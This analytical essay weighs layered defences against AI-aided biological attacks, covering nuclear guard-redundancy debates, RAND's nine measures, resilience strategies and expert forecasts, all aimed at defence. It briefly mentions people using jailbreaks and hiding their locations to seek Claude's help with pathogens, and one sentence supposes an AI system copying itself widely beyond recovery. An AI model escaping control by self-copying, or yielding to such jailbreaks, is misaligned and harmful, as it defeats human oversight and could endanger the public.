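A barrier that stops people without generating a report gives investigators nothing to work with. If an AI model refuses a question and nobody keeps a record, the user can ask again without consequence. A Belfer Center proposal would therefore require DNA companies to report customers who fail legitimacy checks. AI companies can notice suspicious behaviour too. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases that Anthropic made public, in which people hid their locations and sought Claude's help to make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. People also hide their locations for innocent reasons, so such a case may mean little without other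 evidence.

Combining companies' reports can narrow the list of suspects. Suppose a million customers include ten attackers, and two companies each flag 80% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else. Investigators who follow up one company's flags will find about eight attackers among 50,000 innocent people. If they follow up only the customers both companies flag, they will find about six among 2,500. This assumes that the companies make independent mistakes. Both may well flag a scientist who studies dangerous pathogens, so the real list would be longer, and the extra investigations would fall on people whose work defenders need.

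### Sagan's warning

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. His first reason was common-cause failure: an added guard who was working with the terrorists could disable the whole force from inside. If each guard had a 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance of having at least one traitor would be 5% in a force of five and 18% in a force of 20.

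His second reason was that guards may make less effort when they expect colleagues to do the work. His third was overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. Both could happen with AI safeguards. A model developer might relax its biology filter because DNA companies screen orders, and a DNA company might screen lightly because it expects AI models to refuse dangerous requests. If this raised the miss rate of three layers from 20% to 40% each, 6.4% of attempts would get through all three, compared with 4% for two layers that each still missed 20%.

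*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as its guard force grew. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared failures. Because the simulation started from those hypotheses, it can show what they imply but not how strong the effects are at a real site.

Layers also obstruct legitimate users. If three layers each independently wrongly stop 5% of them, about 14% will be refused at least once, and some may move to a supplier with fewer checks. Layers that only keep records or review orders afterwards burden users less, but they may come too late to stop a first attempt.

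### How much extra guards help

Bunn replied that Sagan had shown why officials should think carefully about the size of a guard force, but had not shown that extra guards would fail to help. He added to Sagan's case by citing evidence that some American nuclear plants had responded to the new rules after 2001 with longer shifts, hurried hiring and pressure on pay. But he also showed how much Sagan's result depended on one assumption.

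In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. Bunn tried other rules. If one guard's success is enough and the guards succeed or fail independently, the effectiveness of the whole force is:

| Guards | Each addition takes 15 points off every guard | Each addition cuts every guard's effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts it by 5% | A lone guard is 10% effective, and each addition raises this by a fifth |
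|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Bunn doubts Sagan's rule because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, which suggests that experienced people do not see effectiveness collapse as forces grow. This is weak evidence, since Sagan had argued that officials have political reasons to add guards whether or not they help. Bunn is more persuasive about the benefits of a larger force, which can require two people to be present for critical tasks so that no traitor acts alone. Some American guards had also said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and having more colleagues might persuade them to stay.

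Bunn wanted to settle the matter with data from mock attacks, designed independently of the guard force and carried out on real sites. The same approach would suit AI safeguards if testers attacked all the layers together. If each layer missed 20% of attempts, separate tests would not show whether the layers missed the same ones.

He also objected to measuring effectiveness against one fixed threat. A larger force may add little protection against three attackers but still be the only defence that could stop ten.

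### RAND's nine measures

An August 2026 RAND report on AI-enabled biological weapons bases its approach to layered defence on differences between attackers. The report covers only events at least about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic and focuses on preventing a release, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). RAND sorted attackers into six profiles, from individuals or small groups with few resources to a state whose AI and life sciences nearly match America's.

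Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, groups RAND's nine measures by four purposes. The lead author, Steph Guerra, gives examples for three of these purposes in her interview with Owens and in her own article, *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), and ScholarPeer gives one for detection:

  - Managing access to information. Scientists would have tiered access to biological data, with the tightest limits on the datasets most open to misuse.
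  - Disrupting access to materials. Companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it would have to screen customers and orders.
  - Detecting misuse. AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies would pool warning signs that look like noise to each of them alone.
  - Deterring attacks. Governments would show that they could trace an engineered outbreak to its source and contain it quickly.

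RAND found a trade-off between disruption and deterrence. Defenders may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly cannot block a state, so they have to deter it. Groups driven by ideology are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

RAND's nine measures therefore provide fewer than nine full layers of defence against any one attacker. Suppose access controls stop 80% of lone attackers and 10% of states, while deterrence stops 10% of lone attackers and 80% of states. Each kind of attacker gets past both measures 18% of the time. If each measure stopped 80% of everyone, only 4% would get past both. RAND's plan usefully covers more kinds of attacker, but counting its measures would overstate the protection against each kind.

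Earlier work chose among safeguards in other ways. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) collected existing proposals and rated their likely feasibility and impact. They prioritised seven strategies, including removing dangerous information from models, enforcing existing protections for materials, and checking audit logs before DNA synthesis. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND and the organisation Helena brought together 22 specialists in January 2026. Working in teams, the specialists proposed safeguards and looked for ways those safeguards might fail.

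Ranking measures by feasibility helps officials act soon, but it may delay the ones that need to start earliest. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of RAND's nine measures would take more than four years to build, and that several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. Guerra considers coordination with China particularly important. She also accepts that limiting access to data could slow life-saving research.

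Guerra describes DNA synthesis as a "physical chokepoint" but does not think guarding it is enough, even combined with limits on data. Some attackers can grow biological material themselves, and others have enough expertise to work without AI. She proposes early warning, attribution and rapid response to defend against these attackers.

### Measures that work whatever the pathway

Adding a layer of defence to a guarded pathway does not protect a pathway that defenders have overlooked. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success by the guarded pathway and 4% by an overlooked one, and success would kill a million people. The attacker picks the guarded pathway, so the expected death toll is 50,000. A new layer that cuts the chance of success there to 1% lowers the toll only to 40,000, because the attacker switches to the overlooked pathway. Vaccines and protective equipment that halve the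 deaths from any release would instead lower the toll from 50,000 to 25,000, and defenders would not need to know which pathway the attacker took.

Early detection makes such measures more effective. If cases double every five days, starting a response 15 days sooner means dealing with an eighth as many cases. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes a British programme that analyses the genetic material in samples to find emerging pathogens. Its designers did not have AI-made viruses in mind, but the method is useful because scientists need not know in advance exactly what they are looking for.

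*Deterrence by Resilience*, written by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) for Harvard's Belfer Center, builds a strategy around this idea. They argue that older forms of deterrence are increasingly insufficient, and they want to reduce an adversary's confidence that a biological attack would "succeed, scale, or produce a strategic advantage". Their plan covers prevention, detection, attribution, response and long-term recovery. It includes nationwide wastewater monitoring, better biological forensics, and a trust fund that would release emergency money automatically.

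The plan overlaps with RAND's, since both treat preparedness as a deterrent, but it focuses much more on what happens after a release. It therefore depends less on understanding attackers' motives correctly, because a quick government response saves lives even if the prospect of one doesn't deter a fanatic. The same measures would help in a natural pandemic, so the money is less likely to be wasted if no attack comes.

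In *Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its biodefence programme. The commission wants investment in AI for disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments, forensics, and adaptive DNA screening, and in secure facilities for testing models. It argues that open models and AI-designed sequences create "gaps that no single intervention can close". It is less careful in stating that redesigned versions of dangerous proteins kept their function, because in laboratory tests on harmless proteins, redesigned versions often did not.

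The commission lists its investments without ranking them, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues arrange their main recommendations by stage. Both choices are reasonable for a national strategy, but a minister with a small budget must still decide what to fund first.

General defences also have limits. Surveillance cannot prevent the first infections, and vaccines take time to develop and distribute. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of another RAND study, identifies only one current advantage for defenders (better access to tools, money and knowledge) and warns that it may erode. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, add that AI assistance for attackers may improve much faster than anyone can build physical defences.

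Recovery also matters in cyber attacks. A hospital that can restore its records from protected backups can resume work no matter how the intruder got in, although backups cannot undo the theft of patients' data. Defenders have fewer options for recovery once an AI system has copied itself widely, so early layers of defence matter more in that case.

### What experts expect from combined safeguards

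The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey, published in 2025, of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They estimated the yearly chance, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's answers were:

| Situation | Yearly chance | Chance over ten years at that rate |
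|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

One safeguard was to keep the strongest models' weights private and protect those models against jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The other was a legal requirement for DNA companies to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk AI had added.

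The survey measures opinions, and nobody has observed enough such epidemics to check them. Some participants attend workshops on AI and biosecurity or work at think tanks that study the subject, and they may worry more than other biologists do. The forum post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* argues that surveys like this one are a poor guide to what experts in general believe.

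The experts also underestimated AI progress. Most expected that models would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. By the median expert's forecast, this achievement raised the yearly risk to 1.5%, five times the baseline. However, o3 was among the models in the Active Site trial, which found no significant effect on novices' laboratory work, so the experts may have read too much into the test.

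The surveyed experts' optimism about safeguards depends on conditions that do not yet hold. They assumed that the major economies would require DNA screening, but current American rules cover only federally funded buyers and their suppliers. They also assumed that model weights would be kept private, but public models have been months behind the best private ones. The survey is some evidence that specialists consider the problem manageable, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards now in place would bring the risk down to 0.4%.

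### When to concentrate and when to spread

Defenders can have good reason to concentrate on a step without being certain that it is necessary. Suppose they can run only one of two programmes. The first guards a suspected chokepoint, and would prevent 90% of expected deaths if every pathway uses that step but only 20% if attackers can avoid it. The second improves detection and response, and would prevent 50% in either case. The first programme saves more lives on average if the chance that the step is necessary exceeds about 43%. Defenders who care most about the worst case would still choose the second, because the first might prevent only 20%.

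Concentrating resources on one measure makes most sense when half-finished work is nearly worthless. In the DNA screening model, most of the protection arrives only once coverage is high, so a government that pays for a little screening and a little of something else may get hardly any benefit from the screening. It does better to finish one system before starting the next. Allied bombing of German oil plants also worked because the bombers kept returning before repairs were complete.

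Spreading defences across steps makes more sense when attackers can find out what defenders have left unguarded, as Brown and Cox showed, or when defenders have already made the easy improvements to the best-defended step. It also makes more sense when existing layers share a weakness. The next safeguard should then depend on different data and different people, even if it looks worse than the existing ones when each is tested alone.

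Any decision to concentrate on a chokepoint needs a date for reconsidering it, and that date should depend on how long a replacement would take to build. If the chokepoint will probably last five years and its replacement takes four to build, work on the replacement has to begin within a year. If the chokepoint might last only two years, work should begin now. Several of RAND's measures are in this position, because officials who waited for clear evidence of failure would have neither defence for years.

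For quicker measures, defenders can wait for a sign, if they choose it beforehand. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. A useful trigger is something that people can measure, appears before an attack does, and comes with an agreed response. For biological weapons, a government might use triggers such as these:

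| Premise at risk | Sign | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The number of desktop DNA machines in use passes a set level | Extend the rules to machines that people already own |
| Difficulty | A new laboratory trial finds that AI clearly helps novices | Restrict access to the models concerned |
| Control | More than a tenth of DNA providers fail a realistic test | Require updates and suspend providers that do not make them |

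A trigger can miss a change that nobody thought to measure, so reviews also need fixed dates. Sentinel Bio revised its view of gene-length screening after five months, so a short review twice a year would fit the pace of change, provided the officials conducting it have the authority to move money to another step.
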